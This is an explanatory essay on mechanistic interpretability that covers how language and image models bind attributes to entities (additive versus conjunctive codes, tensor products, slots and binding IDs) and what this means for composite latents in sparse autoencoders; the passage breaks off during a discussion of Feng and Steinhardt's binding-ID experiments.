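# How language models bind attributes to entities, and what this implies for composite latents in sparse dictionaries

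## Features, composite latents and the question of what belongs with what

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what those numbers represent. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs each list from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Many entries have a plain meaning. One might be active wherever the text concerns something red, and another wherever it concerns a triangle. But sometimes a dictionary has a single entry for "red triangle", and it is hard to tell whether the SAE has distorted the model's representation or captured it accurately.

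Part of the answer lies in the binding problem, an older puzzle from psychology and neuroscience. A system that handles several things at once has to track which attributes belong to which thing. Someone who sees a red triangle beside a blue square should not remember a blue triangle, and a model that processes a text about two people in two cities should not swap their cities. How a model tracks these pairings determines which combinations it represents, and therefore which ones a sparse dictionary can find.

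### Activations as sums of features

The models discussed here are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector at each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that in two language models, earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out. Here, an activation is the value of this vector at one position and one layer.

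Most SAE research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that an activation is a weighted sum of directions, one for each property that the model represents at that point. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write it as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" gets their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

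A model has far more properties to represent than its vectors have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active often, the networks represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the networks represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This causes little trouble when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time. Large spaces also have room for many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with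 the number of dimensions.

What counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and committed firmly to none. They noted that "cat" and "car" look like two features, whereas cat plus car looks like a mixture of features. Much of the suspicion about "red triangle" as a feature comes from that intuition.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Under superposition the individual numbers in an activation do not line up with features, so researchers have to search for the directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this with an SAE on a one-layer transformer and extracted a large number of interpretable features. Lightly simplified from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the equations are

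$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias $b_{\text{enc}}$, and applies $\sigma$, a function that in its simplest form sets every negative result to zero. The output $f(x)$ has $m$ entries, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, and nearly all are zero on any given token. Each entry is the activation value of one latent. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset.

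Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise the loss $L$ over a large body of text. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalises activity, in the simplest case by summing the activation values, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ latents with the largest activations.

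Bolik and colleagues reserve "feature" for what the model itself represents and "latent" for what the SAE has learned. The distinction is worth keeping because the SAE's loss doesn't force the two to match. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour, while sparsity is a proxy for interpretability.

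### Composite latents

A composite latent is a single latent that stands for several features occurring together, such as "red triangle". A factored dictionary instead has one latent for "red" and one for "triangle", and both are active on a red triangle. The two can give equally good reconstructions, but sparsity favours the composite when the parts often occur together, because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two.

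To calculate the saving, suppose the model's directions for "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular and have length 1, and an activation contains each at strength 1. The factored dictionary rebuilds it with two latents at 1, for a total activation of 2. A single composite latent that points halfway between the two directions rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The comparison assumes every decoder column has length 1. SAE training often enforces this, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by using tiny activations and huge decoder weights.

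Demian Till points out in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that a composite latent for red triangles improves sparsity only if the separate "red" and "triangle" latents are inactive. The encoder therefore has to switch them off on red triangles, so a latent that seemed to detect red doesn't activate on some red things. Composites can also take up more of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe a model with three colours and three shapes, which a factored dictionary covers with six latents and a composite one with nine. Till argues that when the number of latents is limited, a common combination can displace a rare feature, leaving no latent that represents it even as part of a mixture.

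Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using data whose true features they knew. The data had two sets of two features, and every example combined one feature from each set. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs, whatever the learning rate and penalty strength. Anders and colleagues raise the objection that if features only ever come in pairs, the pairs are the natural description of the data, so they also tried data in which 75 percent of the examples contained a single feature. The SAEs then found the true features more often, though still not reliably. The set-up favours composites in one respect, because there are only four possible pairs, and representing them takes no more latents than representing the four features. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the true features instead as the sets grow and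 each pair becomes rare.

Dictionaries for real language models do not behave like factored ones either. Bolik and colleagues compared the active latents on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", with up to five adjectives before the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's latents, whereas in a factored dictionary it should add latents and leave the noun's own latents alone. The main cause is probably not specific latents taking over from general ones, because Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested design is meant to reduce such takeovers, showed much the same pattern. Interference between neighbouring directions did not seem to account for the losses either. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests a related question, whether the effects of separate latents on a model's output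 add up, by removing latents singly and in groups and comparing the results.

### Who lives where

The examples so far have contained one thing at a time, but "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." describes two people. A list of the features present would include Alice, Bob, Paris, London and something about living in a place. Swapping the cities would leave the list unchanged, so it can't show who lives where. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, which get the same representation if the model merely adds a duck vector to a capybara vector.

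*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of information formally. A feature code has a 1 for every feature present in a scene and a 0 for every feature that is absent. An object code does the same for objects, where an object is a particular set of features. The object code determines the feature code, but the reverse does not hold once several objects are present.

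The theory behind SAEs largely left out binding. Elhage and colleagues mention it in a footnote to *Toy Models of Superposition*, with a red triangle as the example. A red triangle alone poses no difficulty, since there is only one colour and one shape. If there is also a blue square, there is a question of which colour goes with which shape. They write that their work does not address this question and treats the scene as four features that happen to occur together.

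A transformer has an advantage over a single vector because each token has its own position and activation, so Paris and London are represented at different positions. But to answer a question about Bob, the model must still find London's position rather than Paris's, so something must link Bob to London. One candidate is a binding identifier, a tag shared by an entity and its attribute. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes the idea as marking both "square" and "red" as belonging to the first entity. Another candidate would be a separate feature for every pair, such as "Alice in Paris". McCoy and colleagues think a similar scheme is unlikely for words and their grammatical roles, because the model would need an independent representation of every possible combination. The problem is worse for people and places, since a thousand names and a thousand cities need two thousand features if represented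 separately but a million if represented as pairs.

Researchers mainly use two methods to distinguish such possibilities. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a given variable from activations, for instance whether Bob lives in London. If the probe works on new examples, the activations encode that information linearly. The model may not use it, however, and Wattenberg and Viégas warn that probes easily pick up correlations with no causal role. A linear probe can also fail because the information is encoded nonlinearly, so Huang and colleagues compare linear probes with quadratic and more flexible ones.

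Activation patching tests for causes by replacing activations in one run of a model with those from another and observing what changes. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses it on short passages very like the one about Alice and Bob. For that example, the experimenter runs the model on the original text and then on a second one, such as "Carol lives in Rome. Dave lives in Oslo." The experimenter then copies the activations at "Rome" over those at "Paris", leaves the rest of the context unchanged, and asks the model where Alice lives. If the model answers "Rome", the activations at that position determine which city it gives. If it still answers "Paris", they play no part in the answer.

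### Stored and temporary conjunctions

Alice may live in Paris in one text and in Lima in another. Such a pairing, called a temporary conjunction, is arbitrary and lasts only as long as the text that sets it up, so a model cannot have learned it beforehand. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the model has to hold such pairings in its activations, whereas it can recall a fact about the world from its weights. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) also traces the general difficulty of binding to these changing pairings. In an ordinary network, the architecture and the weights largely determine where information flows, and both are fixed at training time, while the pairings change with every input.

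Other combinations recur across thousands of texts, and a model can learn them in training. These are stored conjunctions, such as a known name. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one and found that a latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among other parts. The latent is therefore composite, at least in its geometry, but it is not necessarily a mistake. A model trained on many pages about Einstein may well respond to the name as a unit, and a dictionary without an entry for Einstein would then miss that response.

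Vision research has a similar division. Vanrullen (2009), in *Binding hardwired versus on-demand feature conjunctions*, proposes that the brain recognises familiar objects through a hierarchy of increasingly complex detectors, and binds arbitrary combinations only on demand, using attention. In this proposal, "hardwired" detectors are mostly learned from experience rather than inborn. Attention in a person and attention in a transformer are different mechanisms, so the parallel is limited, but the division makes sense in both because a dedicated detector is useful for a combination that recurs often.

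The same words can describe a fixed combination in one text and a temporary pairing in another. In a manual of European road signs, a red triangle consistently means a warning. In a logic puzzle, a red triangle may appear beside a blue square, and the next puzzle may have a blue triangle and a red square. A latent for "red triangle" could therefore reflect a combination the model has learned as a unit, or a pairing it has just formed from the context. It could also be a by-product of the sparsity penalty, which favours composite latents even where the model represents only the separate parts. If models must represent some conjunctions, it is unclear which composite latents are errors.

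## What one vector can say about which attributes belong together

Whether a model must represent conjunctions depends partly on how it combines vectors. Some methods preserve which colour belongs to which shape, and others lose that information however large the vectors are. Two scenes are enough to show the difference, one with a red triangle and a blue square, and the other with a blue triangle and a red square.

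### The problem in psychology and neuroscience

*Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015) traces the binding problem back at least to 1961, when Frank Rosenblatt described it. The classic demonstration uses a system with four units, for square, triangle, top and bottom. A square above a triangle activates all four units, and so does a triangle above a square, so the activations don't show which shape is on top. In neuroscience, Peter Milner took up the problem in 1974 and Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981. *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* (O'Reilly and Busby, 2001) describes a solution associated with von der Malsburg, in which the neurons for "red" and "triangle" fire together, and the neurons for "blue" and "square" fire together at a different moment.

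In the psychologist Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, the visual system first analyses colour and shape separately, and attention to a location then binds the features there. Much of the evidence came from search tasks. According to *Attention and binding in visual working memory*, people quickly find a target that differs from its surroundings in a single feature, but they are slow to find a blue square among red squares and blue triangles, where only the combination is unique.

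Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) explain in *The eye that binds* that the theory also implies that, without attention, people can assign features to the wrong objects. Treisman and Schmidt looked for such errors by showing people three coloured letters between black digits and asking them to identify the digits first. People often reported a letter in the wrong colour. *Demystifying visual awareness* offers another explanation, that the double task is too complex to perform at once, and notes that the experimenters adjusted the display time to set the difficulty.

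In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the problem a general objection to neural networks, arguing that they are intrinsically limited in expressing directed relations. Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, list three things that, according to this line of criticism, a cognitive system needs: sequences, hierarchies, and variables that can take values. The two coloured scenes test only the last and simplest of these, by checking whether a vector can distinguish "triangle: red, square: blue" from "triangle: blue, square: red".

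### Why a sum of parts loses the pairing

Suppose a system represents an object by adding a vector for its colour, $u(\text{colour})$, to a vector for its shape, $v(\text{shape})$. This is an additive code. The system then adds up the objects in the scene. The scene with the red triangle becomes

$$[u(\text{red}) + v(\text{triangle})] + [u(\text{blue}) + v(\text{square})]$$

and the scene with the blue triangle becomes

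$$[u(\text{blue}) + v(\text{triangle})] + [u(\text{red}) + v(\text{square})]$$

Both sums contain the same four terms, so the two vectors are identical. No later layer can distinguish them, because any function gives the same output for the same input. This holds for vectors with any number of dimensions. If a scene has $n$ objects with $n$ different colours and $n$ different shapes, then $n!$ pairings share one vector, which is 2 pairings for two objects and 720 for six.

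It may seem that the system only needs to treat colours and shapes differently, by passing colours through one matrix $A$ and shapes through another matrix $B$. Writing $c_1, c_2$ for the colour vectors of the two objects and $s_1, s_2$ for their shape vectors, the scene becomes

$$(Ac_1 + Bs_1) + (Ac_2 + Bs_2) = A(c_1 + c_2) + B(s_1 + s_2)$$

Exchanging the two colours leaves $c_1 + c_2$ unchanged, so the two scenes still have the same vector. The matrices mark which vectors are colours and which are shapes, but not which object each colour came from. Wattenberg and Viégas show that a similar formula, $Ax + By$, separates their two scenes with the duck and the capybara. There, $A$ marks the animal on top and $B$ the animal underneath, so each matrix applies to only one animal, whereas in the coloured scenes $A$ applies to both colours.

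A short calculation shows exactly what a summed code needs. Let $r(c, s)$ be the vector for an object with colour $c$ and shape $s$, computed in any way at all. The difference between the two scene vectors is

$$D = r(\text{red}, \text{triangle}) + r(\text{blue}, \text{square}) - r(\text{blue}, \text{triangle}) - r(\text{red}, \text{square})$$

If $r$ is additive, $D$ is zero. The converse also holds. Suppose $D$ is zero for every choice of two colours and two shapes, and pick any reference colour $c_0$ and reference shape $s_0$. Then

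$$r(c, s) = r(c, s_0) + r(c_0, s) - r(c_0, s_0)$$

The right-hand side is a term that depends only on colour, plus a term that depends only on shape, minus a constant, so the code is additive. A code that sums the vectors of its objects can therefore separate scenes like these only if an object's vector cannot be written as a colour term plus a shape term.

### Interaction terms and what they cost

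The most direct repair adds a term that depends on the combination:

$$r(c, s) = u(c) + v(s) + w(c, s)$$

Many different choices of $u$, $v$ and $w$ give the same $r$, so we need a convention to fix the split. We can put the vectors $r(c,s)$ in a table with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. Let $m$ be the average of the whole table, $a(c)$ the average of row $c$ minus $m$, and $b(s)$ the average of column $s$ minus $m$. Then $m + a(c) + b(s)$ is the least-squares additive fit to the table, and the remainder $w(c,s)$ is the interaction part. Analysis of variance uses the same split. The additive part cancels in $D$, so only the interaction part can separate the two scenes. A code with a nonzero interaction part is a conjunctive code.

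With 10 colours and 10 shapes, there are 20 units if each part has its own unit, and 100 if each combination does. The additive part of the table spans at most 19 dimensions: one for $m$, nine for the rows and nine for the columns, because the ten row differences add up to zero and so do the ten column differences. The interaction part can span up to $9 \times 9 = 81$ dimensions, though a model may use far fewer.

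The standard example of an interaction term is the tensor product, which Paul Smolensky introduced for this purpose in 1990. It represents a pair by the outer product $cs^\top$, a matrix that contains every product of an entry of the colour vector with an entry of the shape vector. Let red be $(1,0)$, blue $(0,1)$, triangle $(1,0)$ and square $(0,1)$, with colours as rows and shapes as columns. The scene with the red triangle and the blue square is

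$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the scene with the blue triangle and the red square is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices differ, and the pairing is easy to recover from them. Multiplying a scene's matrix by the triangle vector gives the triangle's colour, which is $(1,0)$ (red) in the first calculation and $(0,1)$ (blue) in the other.

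The drawback is size, because when each colour and each shape has its own unit, every entry of the matrix is a dedicated unit for one pair. Adding ten sizes to the ten colours and ten shapes raises the number of entries from 100 to 1,000, while the number of units for individual attributes rises only from 20 to 30. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020) note in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations* that the dimension grows exponentially with depth for nested structures.

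Dedicated units also generalise poorly. Greff and colleagues give the example of a system that is shown a circle for the first time. If it has separate units for positions, it can immediately represent where the circle is, but if it has only units for combinations such as "square at the top", it has no unit to use.

### Conjunctive codes without a unit for every pair

O'Reilly and Busby accept that binding requires conjunctive coding but deny that it requires a unit for every conjunction. They argue that a unit can respond to several combinations, which they call coarse coding, and that this avoids the combinatorial explosion. They illustrate it with three colours, three shapes and scenes of two objects that differ in both respects. Six units, one for each colour and shape, cannot distinguish a scene from the one with its colours swapped. Adding a single unit that is active whenever the scene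 contains a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle removes every ambiguity, although that unit alone does not identify any pair. It is off for a red triangle with a blue square and on for a red square with a blue triangle.

The trick extends to 10 colours and 10 shapes if the extra unit can take graded values. The colours and the shapes are each numbered from 1 to 10, and each object contributes the product of its two numbers. If red and triangle are both 1, and blue and square are both 2, a red triangle and a blue square contribute $1 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$, while a blue triangle and a red square contribute $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$. Swapping the colours changes the total by the difference between the colour numbers times the difference between the shape numbers, which is never zero when the objects differ in both colour and shape. So one dimension of interaction can be enough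 to distinguish the two pairings when there are two objects, while a complete set of dedicated units, one for each combination of colour and shape, would take 100.

A little noise would erase the difference between some pairings in this example, because totals can be as large as 200 and some swaps change them by only 1. The code also fails with three objects. Pairing colours 1, 2 and 3 with shapes 1, 3 and 2 gives a total of 13, and so does pairing them with shapes 2, 1 and 3. A practical code needs more interaction dimensions to be reliable and to handle crowded scenes. The number depends on how many objects appear together and how much noise the system must tolerate, and it need not equal the number of possible pairs.

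O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to test whether it would learn such codes. Its input was two objects in a 4-by-4 grid, and it answered questions about what was where and how the objects were related. It had 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible inputs. Many units responded to loose combinations of object, location and relation, while others responded to a location regardless of the object, or to object features regardless of the location. After training on about a quarter of the inputs, the network had an error rate of about 5 percent on familiar objects in new places. On two objects left out of training, the error rate levelled off at about 15 percent. Coarse conjunctions therefore need not prevent generalisation, although the task was small. O'Reilly and Busby think the brain also needs selective attention to solve its binding problems.

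Conjunctive coding therefore doesn't require dedicated units. The calculation with $D$ proves that the code must have an interaction part when several objects share one summed vector. The proof allows that part to be either one unit for "red triangle" and another for "blue square", or a faint pattern spread over hundreds of units.

A family of models called vector symbolic architectures makes the spread-out version systematic. They assign each colour and each shape a long random vector, often with entries of only $+1$ and $-1$, and bind a pair by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, written $\odot$. The result has the same length as its inputs. Multiplying by the same vector twice cancels it, because every entry squared is 1, so a system can ask for the triangle's colour by multiplying the whole scene by the triangle vector:

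$$(\text{red} \odot \text{triangle} + \text{blue} \odot \text{square}) \odot \text{triangle} = \text{red} + \text{blue} \odot \text{square} \odot \text{triangle}$$

The last term resembles none of the stored colours, so it acts as noise, and the nearest stored colour is red. Frady and colleagues prove that this entry-by-entry product is a compressed version of Smolensky's tensor product, using results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering vectors with few non-zero entries from a small number of measurements. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly as $K \log(M/K)$, where $M$ is the number of possible items and $K$ the number present at once. For two objects, increasing the number of possible pairs from 100 to 10,000 only about doubles the dimensions needed.

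Dense random vectors look unlike the sparse activity of many neural networks, so Frady and colleagues also searched for binding operations that keep vectors sparse. Their best candidate works on vectors divided into blocks, with one active position per block. Binding two vectors adds their active position numbers within each block, wrapping around at the end. In a block of ten, red at position 3 and triangle at position 4 give an active unit at position 7. Many pairs of vectors give position 7 in that block, but few give the same result in every block. Frady and colleagues found that binding worked ideally for these block codes but lost information for sparse vectors in general.

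Compression makes the parts harder to recover. A bound product resembles neither of its factors, so a system that stores "red triangle" as a product cannot detect red by comparing that product with the vector for red. If neither factor is known, the system has to search the combinations. The resonator networks of Frady and colleagues do this by testing many guesses at once and refining them in a loop. They usually find the right factors if the problem is within their capacity, but they are not guaranteed to converge. Pure products also discard similarity, since "red triangle" and "red square" end up almost perpendicular. An additive part keeps the vectors for red things similar, so a model that must generalise about red things could benefit from using it alongside the product.

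### Slots and tags

A different repair leaves the object's own code additive and gives each object its own matrix:

$$M_1(c_1 + s_1) + M_2(c_2 + s_2)$$

Each matrix acts as a slot. If the triangle is in slot 1 in both scenes, the two scene vectors differ by $(M_1 - M_2)(c_{\text{red}} - c_{\text{blue}})$. This is non-zero unless the two matrices map the difference between red and blue to the same vector. The formula has no interaction between colour and shape, but it has one between a feature and its slot, because red in slot 1 is not the sum of a red vector and a vector for slot 1.

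If every slot has its own 20 part units, two objects take 40 units and five take 100, as many as a full set of conjunction units. O'Reilly and Busby consider separate slots implausible once the number of roles and objects grows. Slots can overlap to save space. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that suitable random matrices keep the slots' contents nearly perpendicular within one space, though reconstruction error increases. The vector symbolic version multiplies each object's vector entry by entry by a random label vector, then adds the results.

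Slots also make it harder to read which attributes belong together. If the red triangle is in slot 1 in some scenes and slot 2 in others, no single direction stands for "red triangle". A linear probe averages over the two cases and detects only that red and a triangle are present. A quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of numbers from the same vector, can detect whether red and triangle share a slot. It multiplies the evidence for each within a slot and adds the results across slots.

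The remaining repair is to keep several vectors instead of adding everything into one. Give the vectors for red and triangle a shared tag $t_1$, and those for blue and square a shared tag $t_2$:

$$c_{\text{red}} + t_1, \qquad s_{\text{triangle}} + t_1, \qquad c_{\text{blue}} + t_2, \qquad s_{\text{square}} + t_2$$

To find the triangle's colour, a system looks for the colour vector whose tag matches the triangle's. Adding tags is enough, and no term depends on the combination of red and triangle. But the vectors have to stay separate, because their sum is the four parts plus $2t_1 + 2t_2$, which is the same for both scenes. Von der Malsburg's synchrony is a tag of this kind, with the time of firing in place of an added vector. The binding identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models are another.

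Tags save units, but something has to assign them and later machinery has to compare them. Greff and colleagues built an algorithm that sorts an image's pixels into groups without explicit tags. It encodes each group separately with a network trained to repair corrupted images, moves each pixel to the group that predicts it best, and repeats. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, it scored above 0.5 on all six sets of artificial images and above 0.8 on four of them.

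### Image models that pool a scene into one vector

Several widely used image models compress a whole picture into one vector, so they can be used to test what trained networks do when several objects share a vector. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image–text pairs so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To label a picture, CLIP chooses the text whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's. If its encoders represented only the parts, they would fail in the way the calculation predicts, even if they didn't compute a literal sum over objects.

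*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of whether CLIP represents which colour belongs to which shape. It showed CLIP pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, each with one correct label and four wrong ones. With a single object, CLIP was right more than 92 percent of the time. With two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and accuracy fell to between 7 and 31 percent on different sets of colour–shape pairs. Random guessing gives 20 percent. A model that knew only which colours and shapes were present would score about 33 percent, because it could rule out labels with absent features but would have to guess among the correct label and the two swapped ones.

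Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text encoder with models that combine words by explicit rules. Two of them, plain addition and a version that gives colour and shape words different roles, represent a label as a sum of one vector for the colour and one for the shape. If scores are inner products, the scores of "red cube" and "yellow sphere" then add up to the same total as those of "red sphere" and "yellow cube", so two true labels can never both score higher than both false ones, whatever the image encoder does. These models scored 20 to 21 percent on new pairs. Another model, which multiplies a shape vector by a colour matrix, doesn't have this limit. It scored 99 percent on its training pairs but less than 1 percent on new ones. An interaction term like this makes binding possible, but a network can also use it to memorise pairs.

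Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, later confirmed that CLIP does little better than chance at choosing between a correct caption and one with the colours exchanged, with accuracies between 50 and 56 percent. They then trained linear probes on the image vectors alone to predict the colour of a given object in scenes with two objects. The probes were right 96 percent of the time on simple rendered shapes, and probes on text vectors were right essentially every time. Both results are well above the 50 percent or so that a probe could reach by knowing the two colours present and guessing between them, which is a fairer baseline than the 12 percent from guessing at random among eight colours.

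CLIP's vectors therefore contain the pairing, but the two encoders represent it differently. Koishigarina and colleagues trained one matrix to transform the text vectors, without changing either encoder, and accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58 to 95 percent on the rendered shapes. In a version of Treisman's search task, a linear classifier using the image vectors could tell whether a red sphere was present among green spheres and red cubes more than 80 percent of the time, with up to 35 objects in view.

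Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, come closest to measuring the additive and interaction parts directly. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging over scenes that contain it, and did the same for each colour, shape or other property. For text, sums of two object vectors explain 90 percent of the variance in the scene vectors, and sums of property vectors alone explain 83 percent. For images, the figures are 75 and 30 percent, but they rise to 84 and 71 percent when the estimates account for an object's position in the scene. So in images, much of what looks like interaction between properties depends on where the objects are, as it would in a slot code.

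The interaction part is small by this measure, but it carries most of the information about which attributes belong together. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the property vectors from CLIP's image vectors, the accuracy of linear probes for properties fell from 94 to 5 percent, while the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96 to 85 percent. When they subtracted the object vectors instead, both kinds of probe collapsed. After the first subtraction, probes can identify objects much better than properties because the interaction part averages to zero over all shapes for every colour. No direction in it stands for red in general, although "red triangle" can still have its own direction. Probes also identified objects 71 percent of the time with an untrained image encoder, so some interaction comes simply from passing an image through a nonlinear network.

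CLIP's interaction part does not seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict scene vectors from a list of the objects' properties and tested them on scenes made of new combinations. Probes on the predicted image vectors never identified more than 20 percent of the objects. In contrast, models they trained from scratch on artificial scenes with 400 possible objects reliably recognised unseen objects after training on about half of the 400. With 2,500 or more possible objects, training on about 30 percent was often enough. A formula that multiplies property vectors together described these models well, and across about 500 of them, those that fitted it better also generalised better. The matrix that repaired CLIP's captions does not contradict the CLIP result, because Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP kept pairings apart, not whether it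 extended them to new combinations.

Other researchers have tried to measure binding without relying on a particular task. *The Binding Problem in Vision Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a binding score based on the angles between the subspaces that represent different properties. They checked the score with probes and built a set of paired images that contain the same features in different pairings. These checks are needed because an additive code can place its colour and shape directions at any angle and still fail to record which colour goes with which shape. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) found that, across 21 image encoders, standard measures of how evenly vectors spread through their space barely correlated with binding accuracy (0.02 to 0.11). The sensitivity of an encoder's output to changes in its input was a better predictor.

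In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang and colleagues measured, in bits, how much information DINOv2 carries about which colours and shapes belong together. DINOv2 is an image model that produces one summary vector for the whole picture and a separate vector for each patch. Each scene contained 18 objects, drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes, and specifying which objects are present takes 39.9 bits. A linear probe on the summary vector recovered 5.7 bits, of which only 0.3 were information beyond which colours and shapes were present. A quadratic probe recovered 17.9 bits, and a deep network recovered 19.4, or 48.5 percent of the total.

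The contrast with Koishigarina and colleagues' successful linear probes may come from the different models or from having 18 objects instead of two. Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe that multiplies a colour projection by a shape projection and reuses both across objects. It recovered only 2.4 bits less than the full quadratic probe. They interpret this as evidence of a conjunctive encoding, but the probes cannot distinguish that from a slot code in which objects change slots from scene to scene.

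The patch vectors kept far more information about which objects were present. A probe that learned which patches to attend to recovered 92.2 percent of it, and when the target object was in the picture, the probe's attention was almost always highest on that object's patch.

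## Binding identifiers: how language models tag entities and attributes

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so it can mark which vectors go together with shared tags, called binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt edited a model's activations to test whether language models do this.

### The capitals task

Their main experiments use contexts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" followed by "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". The question is which city Bob lives in, and the answer is Bangkok. The people are the entities, the countries are the attributes, and every name and country is a single token. Bangkok does not appear in the text, so the model has to connect Bob to Thailand and recall Thailand's capital. Unless stated otherwise, the model is LLaMA-30b.

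The hypothesis is that the model numbers the entity-attribute pairs. For pair number $k$, counting from 0, the activations at the entity's token depend only on the entity $e$ and on $k$, and those at the attribute's token depend only on the attribute $a$ and on $k$. Feng and Steinhardt write these functions as $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with Bob's number. The activations here are the residual stream at every layer. For entities, they also include the residual stream at the token right after the name, because both tokens turned out to carry binding information.

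At least two rival explanations are possible. The activations at "Thailand" might represent the conjunction of Bob and Thailand. Or the model might rely on word position, since "Thailand" is closer to "Bob" than to "Alice".

### Testing for partners and for position

Feng and Steinhardt tested the first rival hypothesis by activation patching. In one example, they replaced the activations at "France" with those at "Italy" from a text that places Carol there, and froze the rest of the context so that the change could not spread to Bob or Thailand. If the activations at "Italy" recorded that Carol lives there, the model would have no country for Alice. Instead it gave Rome as Alice's city and still gave Bangkok as Bob's. When they copied the activations at both "Carol" and "Italy", the model placed Carol in Rome and rated all the candidate cities about equally likely for Alice, whose activations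 had been replaced.

This property is called factorizability. It is evidence against the model storing "Alice in France" as a unit at the country's token. Whatever links France to Alice cannot depend on who Alice is, because activations substituted from Carol's context work just as well.

LLaMA models encode position inside attention, by rotating the vectors that attention compares through an angle that depends on each token's position. Changing the angle therefore changes a token's apparent position without changing its activations. Feng and Steinhardt used this to test whether position determines the pairing. They gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped, and then did the same with the countries. If position determined the pairing, the answers should have switched, but moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving a country later in the text made its capital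 somewhat more likely as an answer, whichever person the question was about. They treat this as a general bias towards later text and correct for it in their accuracy scores by subtracting each answer's median log probability.

This second test changes position only when the model reads the stored activations. The model has already computed them from the text in its original order, so a tag could still depend on which pair came first.

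### Swapping the tags

Feng and Steinhardt then made the hypothesis more specific. They proposed that the model simply adds the tag to the vector for the content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

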